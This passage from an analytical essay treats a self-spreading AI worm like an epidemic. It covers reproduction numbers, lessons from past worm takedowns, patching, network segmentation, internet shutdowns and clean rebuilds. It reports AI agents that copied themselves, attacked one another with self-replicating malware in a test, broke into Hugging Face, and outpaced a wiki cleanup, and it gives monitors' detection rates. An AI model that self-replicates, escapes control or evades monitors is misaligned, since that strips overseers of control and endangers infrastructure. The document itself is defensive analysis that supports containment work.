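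Anthropic advised making systems harder to spread through and also preparing for replicators that "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The second recommendation goes well beyond the results, because completing a simplified test does not show that an AI could survive for years while owners, manufacturers and internet providers try to remove it.

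### How outside experts reacted

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he calls the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". His summary leaves out the more important result, that stronger models completed the whole process in the simplified tests. He is still right that this falls far short of an outbreak, and Anthropic's talk of permanent replicators gives some support to his charge of exaggeration.

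Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried than Martin about a worm that could improvise ways to take over devices. He accepted that Anthropic had worked under controlled conditions, but thought an AI spread over many devices, with no central service behind it, might be hard to contain. This does not really contradict Martin's assessment of the present danger, since Li was considering what would happen if the remaining obstacles disappeared.

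Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it reasonable to consider the scenario, given the incidents with AI agents over the previous three months, but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said that nobody yet knew how likely it was, and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The experiments do little to reduce this uncertainty, because they measure what an AI can do when researchers tell it to spread. The probability of an outbreak also depends on whether somebody releases such a system or an agent starts spreading without instructions.

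In an August 2026 test, Anthropic gave agents conflicting tasks, and they used self-replicating malware on each other. The test is a reason to think such malware could appear without a person asking for it.

### From test networks to the internet

All 33 machines in the Toronto experiment had a weakness the worm might be able to use. Guan and colleagues call this density artificial and say they were not testing whether the worm could find scattered targets among well-protected machines. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, a worm that spent equal time on each would infect roughly one new machine every three days, instead of the three a day seen in the test. A worm that could quickly recognise an unpromising machine would lose less time, but the experiment doesn't show how well the prototype could do that.

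The network was also undivided, so a copy on any machine could try to reach all the others. The researchers describe this as a worst case and think that even basic divisions would have limited the worm substantially. Many companies divide their networks to some extent, although often less than their security staff would like.

The network also had no antivirus software or active firewall, and no staff were looking for the worm or cleaning machines. With a recovery rate of zero, any worm that can spread keeps spreading until it runs out of machines it can infect. The Toronto runs therefore cannot show whether R0 would be above one on a defended network, as it would have to be for an outbreak to grow there.

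The prototype might have been fairly easy to notice. Guan and colleagues report that it left consistent traces that monitoring systems could look for, and they deliberately gave it no way to hide. A criminal would not hold back like this, so the test may understate the danger in this respect. A lack of defenders also can't explain every success that AI agents have had, since Hugging Face was a working company and not a test network.

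Slow spread is the defenders' main advantage, because people can do a lot in five days. Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as AI models become more efficient and hardware gets faster. Even at the speed seen in the test, slow spread helps only defenders who detect the worm and can act on what they find.

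## Containing an outbreak without a shutdown

Health officials can end an outbreak without locking everyone down if they bring the effective reproduction number, Re, below one. In the standard model, Re = (β/μ) × S/N, where β is the infection rate, μ is the rate at which infections end, and S/N is the susceptible share of the population. Testing, contact tracing, isolation and treatment raise μ, distancing lowers β, and vaccination lowers S. The effects multiply, so no single measure has to work perfectly. If a disease has an R0 of 6, halving the infection rate, the length of infections and the susceptible share brings Re down to 0.75. Each measure has a counterpart on computer networks. Many malicious programs also receive commands from a server, and defenders can sometimes cut that connection, an option that medicine lacks.

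### Finding infected machines

Doctors usually have to test patients one at a time, but defenders can sometimes find infected computers without testing each one, because many malicious programs regularly contact a server for instructions. Defenders who gain control of the server's address can point it to a harmless machine, known as a sinkhole, which records every infected computer that contacts it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used more than five years of sinkhole records to follow Conficker, the Windows worm of 2008, across 34,000 networks.

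Sinkhole records can mislead, though. As with Mirai, counting internet addresses overstates infections, sometimes tenfold within days. The records also miss any program that doesn't contact the sinkhole. Defenders depend on the owners of individual machines to find those programs, and many owners have no security staff.

Contact tracing should be easier on a network in one respect, because computers keep exact records, while patients forget whom they met. But different organisations hold different parts of the trail. A sinkhole records an internet address, and usually only the internet provider knows which customer was using it at the time. The trail can also leave the network, since Conficker's second version could travel on USB sticks. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that companies cleaned their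 computers and then infected them again when employees plugged the sticks back in.

Isolating a laptop costs much less than isolating a person, who needs food and perhaps lost wages. The difficulty is doing it quickly enough.

### How quickly filters have to act

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, calculated how quickly and widely defenders would have to block a worm to contain it. The researchers modelled their worm on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. In the simulations, each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second, and every attempt on a vulnerable machine succeeded. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks. They set the 95% requirement because a worm that is lucky early on can spread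 much faster than average.

Researchers compared two kinds of filter. One blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, which amounts to isolating cases. It worked only if every network learned of each infected machine within 20 minutes. The other recognises the worm's traffic and blocks it whichever machine sends it. Defenders using this filter had up to two hours to respond, because identifying the worm once was enough to stop every copy.

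The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number. The simulated internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, and 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine would find a victim about every 20 minutes. If defenders isolated each infected machine in less time than that, it would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out. If they took 40 minutes, it would infect about two.

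Faster worms leave defenders much less time. If a worm spread ten times as fast as Code Red, defenders could hold it to 10% of vulnerable machines by blocking infected machines within three minutes or by filtering the worm's traffic within 18 minutes. If it spread a hundred times as fast, even traffic filters would have to be working within two minutes.

These limits assume that every network takes part and receives warnings at the same moment. Moore and colleagues then kept the two-hour reaction time but let only some networks filter, using a map of the real internet with 338,652 vulnerable machines. When three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, a worm like Code Red could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. The 40 largest internet providers could keep infections below 5% on their own, because most traffic crosses their networks. Against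 a worm ten times as fast, even the 100 largest providers could not guarantee keeping infections below 18%, no matter how quickly they reacted. Their filters covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the worm spread through the rest.

The study is probably too optimistic about detection. It accounts for detection time but does not show that anyone could detect a worm within minutes, and it assumes that filters never block legitimate traffic by mistake. It also assumes that every copy of the worm looks alike. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that if each copy needed its own description, filtering the worm's traffic would work no better than blocking infected machines one by one. Defenders would then have 20 minutes, rather than two hours, to respond to a worm as fast as Code Red. An AI worm that varies its approach could reduce their response time toward that lower limit.

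But AI worms have so far been much slower than Code Red. According to 字母榜, an agent and its copies in one Palisade Research demonstration made three successive jumps between machines on three continents in two hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per jump. The targets were easy, and a faster model would shorten the interval. At that pace, though, a competent security team that was alerted in time could isolate each machine before it infected another.

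### Dividing networks

Social distancing requires people to give something up every day, and they tire of it. A company can divide its network once and leave the divisions in place for years, although staff may find some tasks less convenient.

Epidemiologists sometimes count infected households instead of infected people, and the same method helps with divided networks. Suppose a company divides 1,000 machines into 20 segments of 50. A worm that enters a segment infects every machine in it, but each infected segment infects an average of only 0.5 others. An outbreak that starts in one segment will then reach an average of about two segments, or 100 machines, before it dies out. The company doesn't have to stop the worm inside a segment, as long as few copies cross between segments.

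Divisions between networks can be less complete than they look. In *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the U.S. Justice Department alleges that two recent botnets, Kimwolf and JackSkid, infected devices behind home routers, where many people assume they are shielded.

Another form of distancing limits how often a computer may contact machines that are new to it. Moore and colleagues describe one such proposal, which could slow a worm by up to ten times with little effect on ordinary use if everyone adopted it. Infections would still grow exponentially. The limit might also do little against a worm like the Toronto prototype, which spent its time querying an AI model about each target and did not need to contact new machines rapidly.

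### Cutting off the controllers

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker later exploited. The worm appeared on 21 November, and defenders contained it mainly by cutting it off from its author. Infected computers tried to contact 250 internet domains a day for instructions. The list changed daily, but researchers worked out how the worm generated it and could predict the next domains.

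In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run internet domains formed what became the Conficker Working Group. They registered or blocked the domains the worm generated before its author could use them. *Conficker Summary and Review*, published by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, records that Microsoft also offered a $250,000 reward. The worm's author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 domains a day from 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with organisations in more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded.

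The working group also made small errors on two occasions in March, which let the attackers reach part of the botnet, according to Asghari and colleagues. The Rendon Group reports that nearly a million computers received the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, so blocking domains no longer stopped every update. In April, some of those machines began showing their owners advertisements for fake antivirus software. Even so, nobody used Conficker for the attack on critical infrastructure that many specialists had feared. The working group deserves some of the credit, but the Rendon Group acknowledges that publicity may have scared off Conficker's author, or that the author may never have planned such an attack.

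Keeping the domains required people and money for as long as the botnet lasted. In late 2008 the security company FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye kept control for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to, and the criminals took the botnet back.

WannaCry was easier to stop, through luck. On the afternoon of the outbreak, 12 May 2017, Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered it for about ten dollars to track the infections. This activated a kill switch, because the worm was designed to stop whenever that address answered, and the main outbreak slowed sharply within hours. The kill switch did not unlock files already locked, and it could not help computers that couldn't reach the address. Variants without a working kill switch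 also appeared, and one of them halted production at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC in August 2018.

On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other equipment belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against people suspected of running them. The U.S. Justice Department thanked about twenty companies and organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Cloudflare, for their help. Some attacks from the botnets' three million devices had reached a record of about 30 terabits per second.

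Defenders had already tried publicizing the flaw that let Kimwolf spread so quickly. The company Synthient disclosed it on 2 January, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several new botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices. After the March operation, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported on 21 May. Months later, Kimwolf's developers released a version designed to make its command channels harder to seize, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*.

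The takedown's effect on attacks is hard to judge. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks larger than one terabit per second in the first half of the year, about six times as many in the second quarter as in the first. The company also saw a shift from botnets to attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers. The takedown may have caused this shift by weakening the botnets, but the figures can't confirm it.

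All three responses depended on a weakness in the malware's design or operation. Conficker's domains were predictable, WannaCry contained a kill switch, and the 2026 botnets used servers that investigators could seize. The WannaCry response needed no outside cooperation, but the other two required courts, companies and domain registries to act together. The botnets' developers adapted afterwards.

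### Cleaning up

Cutting off a botnet's controllers doesn't clean the infected machines. A year after Conficker appeared, its two older versions were still on 5 to 13 million computers, and the Working Group regarded its inability to clean them as its biggest failure. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million infected machines after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year. Infected computers disappeared more slowly than people replaced Windows XP machines, so the organised clean-up seems to have achieved little.

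Removing a program from a computer is often simpler than curing a person, and most computers suffer no lasting damage. But sick people usually want treatment, while owners of infected computers may not know that anything is wrong. The Conficker worm made this problem worse by disabling updates and blocking security websites.

Several countries set up national centres to warn the owners of infected machines and help them clean up. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on Conficker. This is only limited evidence against such centres in general, because staff at the German centre said that much of their country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Finland, where the authorities and internet providers had worked together on notification and clean-up since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

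Governments sometimes remove infections themselves. Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*, reported that American authorities had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. They blamed it for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States. The U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* described an earlier case, in which the FBI acted against a network of more than 200,000 consumer devices used by Chinese state-backed hackers, sending the devices commands that disabled the malware.

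A doctor normally needs the patient's consent, but in these operations a court gave permission, and many owners probably never knew. Treatment is much faster without asking each owner, but a faulty command could break thousands of devices at once, and a court in Pennsylvania has no authority over a router in Brazil. To use this method during a fast outbreak, governments would need to agree in advance on what they may do to machines in one another's countries.

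### Patching in a hurry

Patching before an outbreak avoids most of these problems. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only a short time to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*). AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws quickly, so defenders benefit only if they install patches before attackers use the same flaws.

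Past patching campaigns were slow. During the Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most vulnerable machines to get the patch, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. In January 2009, more than two months after Microsoft released the patch that blocked Conficker's original route, one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers had not installed it. Some people with pirated copies of Windows avoided updates or could not install them.

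Unlike a vaccine, a published patch can help the attacker, because anyone who studies it may be able to work out what was broken. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains open-source software, said in August that somebody had probed his website for a flaw about ten minutes after the fix became public. Nobody has confirmed whether AI was behind the probe, according to 字母榜. When Madhavapeddy gave an AI model a rough idea of where to look, it found the flaw and produced a working test attack in less than a minute.

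Installing every patch immediately is risky because some patches break the systems they are installed on. Vaccine makers spend months on trials before giving a product to millions of people. Software companies can release an update to a small share of machines first and watch for failures, but the remaining machines stay exposed while they wait. Installing more patches also means more failures. If one patch in 200 breaks something important, an organisation that installs ten a month can expect a failure every 20 months, while one that installs 200 a month can expect a failure every month.

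In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft 365, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, several airlines and the US National Security Agency, among others. The Council on Foreign Relations attributed many of the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. Some people thought they were signs of an attack, but officials said neither hostile governments nor criminals were responsible.

In the Council's article, James Lindsay considered a few hours' delay acceptable if it prevented far more damaging hacks. He is probably right about serious flaws, although nobody can count the attacks that patching prevented. A hospital would need a stricter standard than a hotel chain, because a failed update can harm patients even without an attack.

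Lindsay also worried that small organisations and many government agencies lacked the money or skills to patch in time. These gaps matter because the protection threshold assumes that everyone mixes evenly. If large companies patch and small ones do not, the overall share of protected machines may be high while a worm keeps spreading among the small firms and their suppliers. Measles outbreaks similarly occur in communities with few vaccinated children, even in countries with good national coverage.

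### If there is no central point

In some botnets, infected machines pass instructions to one another, so defenders have no main server to seize. Mozi, which appeared in 2019 and infected routers and similar devices, worked this way. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to remove it, and many people considered the botnet defunct.

More than two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day on average. Earlier studies had found roughly 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and 17,000 in 2022. Nobody seemed to be maintaining the program, and the newest flaw it used dated from 2022. Half the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, yet the total remained steady, so thousands of devices must have been catching it every day. Epidemiologists would call such an infection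 endemic, with an Re close to one.

Infections may persist partly because vulnerable devices keep joining the network. In Pakistan, the number of infected addresses at one internet provider rose from four to 1,014 in 2025. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old or unsupported devices had joined the network. Similarly, measles can persist in a large population because each year's births provide new people to infect.

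The researchers also found 83 long-lived devices, about 0.02% of the network, that 71% of the other devices had listed as contacts. Removing them might disrupt the passing of orders but would not necessarily stop the infections, because every infected device could spread the program by itself.

The end of Sality in 2026 suggests that defenders can disrupt a network of this kind if they have enough time. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long survival to having no central server. On 31 August, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania redirected traffic from infected machines to a sinkhole, with help from Europol and private partners. The botnet once gave its operator access to up to a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*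 (2026). Sality also relied on some ordinary internet domains that investigators could block. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that the longer job of finding and cleaning infected machines was only beginning.

An AI worm that uses a commercial model depends on the company that runs the model, and that company can close the accounts involved, though this takes time. In November 2025 Anthropic described how it had stopped hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, from using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. The Toronto worm reached half of its test network in about five days. Providers would need to detect such use sooner and warn one another, because an attacker banned by one company can switch to another.

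Nobody can cut off an open-weight model in this way, so defenders have to look for the machines that run it. Cloud companies can suspend customers whose accounts a worm has taken over, and owners of hijacked computers may notice the heavy use of memory and processors. These machines could be the best place to intervene, because they are far less numerous than cameras and routers. The advantage will shrink as smaller models become more capable.

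Device makers can reduce the number of easy targets. Britain has banned universal default passwords on new connected products since April 2024. Most duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act are due to apply from December 2027, including a duty to deal with flaws throughout a product's support period. Neither law will fix the millions of older devices already in people's homes.

Internet providers can act sooner by filtering traffic, identifying infected customers and quarantining their machines. But the provider pays for the resulting phone calls and loses annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers left Conficker alone because it no longer seemed dangerous enough to justify the effort. They also found GameOver Zeus, another botnet, on some of the same machines.

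If nobody can cut off the program's controllers or its model, containment depends on removing infections faster than new ones occur. A small example from this year involved web pages rather than infected computers. When an administrator began cleaning up the wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board, the cleanup removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to 字母榜.

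## Switching networks off and rebuilding them

If filters and takedowns don't stop an outbreak, the next option resembles a lockdown. People disconnect machines that may be healthy so that infected ones can't reach them. Companies do this fairly often, and some governments have done it to whole countries, but nobody has done it to the whole internet. All of these are called "shutdowns", even though disconnecting a car factory is expensive but feasible, while disconnecting a continent may be impossible.

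| Scale | Who could order it | What would stop | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its managers | Its production, payments and records | Yes, often |
| One sector | Usually each company for itself | Fuel or banking, for example, and whatever relies on it | Partly, when one dominant company stopped |
| One country | A government with legal power over network operators | Online payments, remote work and most public services | Yes, mostly to suppress protest |
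| The whole internet | Nobody | Nearly all of the above, everywhere | No |

### One organisation

In late August 2025, intruders got into the systems of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The company shut down its computers and stopped production worldwide, as Wells (2025) reported in *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK*. The stoppage lasted five weeks from 1 September. *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) gave January 2026 as the expected date of full recovery, which would take more than twice as long as the stoppage.

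The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack at £1.9 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reported that more than 5,000 other organisations were harmed. The carmaker would bear over half the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, which leaves up to £950 million for suppliers, dealers and others who had no say in the decision. The government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to the company, as the security news site teiss reported. Staying online might have cost more, but the estimate can't show whether switching off was the right choice because it combines the harm done by the intruders with the harm done by the shutdown.

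The shipping company Maersk had no time for an orderly shutdown. NotPetya, a destructive worm that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, reached Maersk's network on 27 June 2017. Staff ran through offices telling colleagues to unplug their computers, but disconnecting the whole network took more than two hours, and by then the worm had done most of its damage. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. Davis gives the same total, 49,000, but describes the machines lost as laptops and printers. Maersk kept about 80% of its usual volume moving during those ten days, much of it by hand, and estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

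The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is a good measure of repair work alone because it involved no attack. Ortutay recalls that the faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not get online to receive the correction. Somebody usually had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. At 15 minutes each, repairing them all would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 1,200 people.

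CrowdStrike said six days later that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were online again. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had been repaired may have been lower. The technicians also knew exactly what was wrong and could trust everything else on the machine, neither of which they could assume after an AI worm.

An AI company can also switch off its own agents before they reach anybody else's machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after its models broke into Hugging Face. A monitoring system alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

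A switch of this kind depends on detecting the attack. Anthropic said its monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour in a test with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 on some attempts but not others. A real attack may offer only one chance to catch it, and the detection rate for a single attempt must have been between 23% and 47%.

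### One sector

Few governments can order an entire sector offline. Aviation is an exception. The American regulator grounded all civilian flights on 11 September 2001. In most sectors each company decides whether to go offline, and a sector stops when a company the others rely on stops.

The usual example is Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. In May 2021 criminals broke into its office computers, and the company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution. The East Coast had fuel shortages for a week, according to *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance for companies that run essential services from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. Colonial shut the pipeline down because it and the office systems depended on each other, even though the intruders had not taken over the equipment that moves the fuel.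 Most of the guidance covers ways to break that dependence beforehand.

The directorate wants operators to be able to disconnect their vital systems from every other network for three months and still deliver the service. No case here comes close to that. Maersk's reinstallation took ten days, and Jaguar Land Rover made no cars during its five-week shutdown. A power company that disconnected its control systems for three months would have to keep producing electricity, with staff doing by hand what the connections had done automatically.

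CISA, the US cyber security agency, published guidance with a similar aim on 5 May 2026. It wants all 16 of the country's critical sectors to be able to work disconnected for weeks or months, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that the guidance is not binding. Both governments had hostile states in mind, but a disconnected water plant is just as hard for an AI worm to reach.

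### One country

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Within minutes, about 90% of the country's networks were cut off from the internet. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. The government also suspended mobile phone service for about a day. Internet access returned around midday on 2 February, after nearly five and a half days.

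The OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost of the country's five-day shutdown at $90 million, or $18 million a day. It counted lost revenue from telecoms and internet services but left out the effects on tourism, call centres and other businesses. The total is less than a twentieth of the estimate for Jaguar Land Rover, even though the country had 80 million people, because the two figures measure different things. The OECD figure is best read as a minimum, and it comes from a time when far less of daily life ran online.

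Egypt could disconnect from the internet because a handful of companies carried nearly all its traffic and obeyed the order. Governments have since cut access hundreds of times, usually in one region. A larger and more open country would find it harder to disconnect. British ministers can direct a telecoms provider to suspend service to protect public safety, and laws older than the internet give an American president emergency powers over communications. Neither country has used such a power to disconnect itself. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the US Congress contains a new emergency shutdown authority, as thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2*. But the bill regulates AI developers, so this seems to be a power over their models that would not reach copies already running on other people's machines.

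RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might use such powers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, investigators traced it to AI agents spreading worldwide without human control.

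In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They wanted ways to switch off particular systems and a list of which infrastructure to unplug first. Nobody had such a list, so they fell back on the government's standard catalogue of critical sectors, which doesn't show which equipment is most at risk. They also wanted an estimate of the damage to society, but had none. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and similar machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. Others worried about who would control the switches.

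In the first week of the exercises, participants didn't know whether China was behind the attack or an AI was spreading by itself. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was an AI, and they could not do both. A pandemic doesn't pose this problem, because health officials treat patients the same way even when people disagree about where the virus came from. Participants did find some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

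About 50 people took part. According to the report's table, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. The exercises are good evidence that informed people could not find a plan, but weaker evidence about what a government would do, because participants had only two hours and the organisers wrote the scenario.

### The whole internet

Vermeer, who co-wrote that report, published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) a month later. It considers three extreme options the United States might use by itself, at short notice, against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Achieving a global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations, which might leave well-shielded data centres working and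 could look to other nuclear powers like the start of a war. Another is to release AI programs that hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks this option is relatively promising but speculative, since people might lose control of those programs too.

The remaining option is a global internet shutdown, which Vermeer thinks is unlikely to work fully. The internet has few true central points. Operators around the world run more than a thousand exchange points and several hundred undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, and most of the companies involved are outside American control. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic might be feasible for a time, but a capable AI might find ways around this. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect everything quickly enough.

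Even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Copies would remain on the machines they had reached, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would also harm the industrial, financial and emergency systems needed for a response. Vermeer said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people propose "wild options" like these without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

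He concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. His conclusion is convincing for the hard case he chose, in which America acts alone and on short notice. But he deliberately left out more local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, so his paper doesn't show that those would fail.

Another proposal would cut off an AI's computing power but leave the network running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested making advanced chips that work only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. A government could then stop an AI by letting the authorisation lapse. This would require every country with such chips to take part, and it would not affect older chips or models small enough to run without advanced ones.

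### What a partial disconnection can do

The main argument against relying on a shutdown to stop a self-spreading AI is that no single switch would stop it. Large AI systems already run across several data centres, and one that could copy itself would have spread further by the time anyone agreed to act. Older computer worms posed the same problem. Disconnecting a machine infected with Conficker protected the machines near it but left millions of others infected.

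By this argument, disconnection can't end an outbreak, but it could still slow one. Vermeer himself expects that losing the fastest connections would seriously impede an AI's spread. Suppose each infected machine infects 0.3 others a day and owners clean a tenth of the infected machines daily. Infections then grow at a rate of 0.2 a day and double every three and a half days, so a thousand infected machines become about 67,000 in three weeks. If a partial disconnection halves the infection rate while cleaning continues at the same pace, growth falls by three quarters, to 0.05 a day, and the doubling time rises to two weeks. After three weeks, there are about 2,900 infected machines.

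This works only against a worm that spreads slowly. Halving Slammer's infection rate would have gained defenders only minutes. The AI worms in tests have spread slowly enough for this to help, and large models also take a long time to copy. A 400-gigabyte model takes about nine hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second and more than a month over one of 1 megabit per second. If a worm's copies rely on a model running elsewhere, cutting their connection to it stops them from making new decisions, even if the worm's files remain in place.

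The calculation also assumes that disconnecting networks doesn't slow cleaning. If technicians can't talk to each other or receive patches, the cleaning rate could fall as much as the infection rate. In the example, if both halved, infections would still double every week. The connections that responders use therefore need to stay open, which is a reason to choose in advance what to cut.

### Rebuilding in order

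A clean rebuild begins with isolation. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published a second guide, *CI Fortify* (2026), which explains how to isolate systems in steps. The partners were agencies from Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, including the FBI (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*). In the guide's example, an imaginary electricity company first blocks staff who connect from home, and then those who reach the control systems from elsewhere on its premises. Next it cuts the links between its offices and its control systems, then the less important links to other power companies, and finally all remaining links. The company decides beforehand what event will trigger each step.

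Isolation often fails because of forgotten connections. A control room may have its own network but still rely on the head office for logins, backups, the service that looks up machines' addresses, or the correct time. Testing one system at a time can miss these dependencies, so the guide recommends testing all vital systems together. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan.

Responders then have to work out what they can trust. If an intruder was present for a month, every backup from that month may be compromised, and restoring an older one loses a month of records. Davis notes that Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, hid for 18 months before it attacked, and few businesses could survive losing 18 months of records. The practical answer is to reinstall programs from copies known to be sound and to check recent data before loading it. The Australian guidance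 asks operators to keep tested copies of software, settings and procedures offline, along with spare equipment. Checking is harder when a worm rewrites its own code, as the Toronto prototype did.

Identity systems come next, because an intruder who still controls them can get back into any machine that staff have cleaned. These systems record who may log in and what each person may do. Maersk kept about 150 copies of this record around the world so that it could restore one from the others, but it had not planned for losing them all at once. NotPetya destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to Britain by plane.

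Staff also need a way to communicate that the intruder can't read or block. Davis reports that the attack wiped the contacts from Maersk employees' phones, which were synchronised with the company's email. A printed list of phone numbers would have been very useful for reaching colleagues.

Organisations restore services in order of priority, which isn't always obvious. Jaguar Land Rover restored invoicing and spare-parts distribution before it restarted its assembly lines, because suppliers were running out of money. The July guide tells operators of essential services to work out how much hospitals, the military and other critical customers need, in megawatts or gallons a day, and then find the smallest set of systems that can deliver it. Many organisations would be competing for the same specialists, so a plan that relies on the usual contractor may fail.

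### Reconnecting

Reconnecting a network is like ending a lockdown, with the same risk of a second wave. Suppose responders clean 100,000 machines but fail on 0.01% of them, leaving ten infected. If each infected machine goes on to infect 1.5 others on average, and infections end at a constant rate, each of the ten remaining infections has a 1/1.5, or two-thirds, chance of dying out without starting an outbreak. The chance that all ten die out is (2/3)^10, which is less than 2%, so a new outbreak is almost certain even though 99.99% of the machines were cleaned successfully.

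If patches and new divisions in the network have reduced the average number of machines each copy infects to 0.8, the ten surviving copies will lead to about 40 more infections before the spread stops. Time offline is therefore better used making machines hard to infect than hunting for the last copy. Governments learned something similar in 2020, when cases rose again wherever a lockdown ended with most people still susceptible.

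Isolation can leave machines easier to infect because they miss patches while disconnected. Staff also carry files in on USB sticks, and the computer they use to scan the sticks may be missing updates too, according to the July guide. Reconnecting a few machines at a time, watching them and staying able to disconnect them again limits the damage. How long to watch them depends on how long the program can lie dormant, which nobody knows for an AI worm.

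### Power and telecoms

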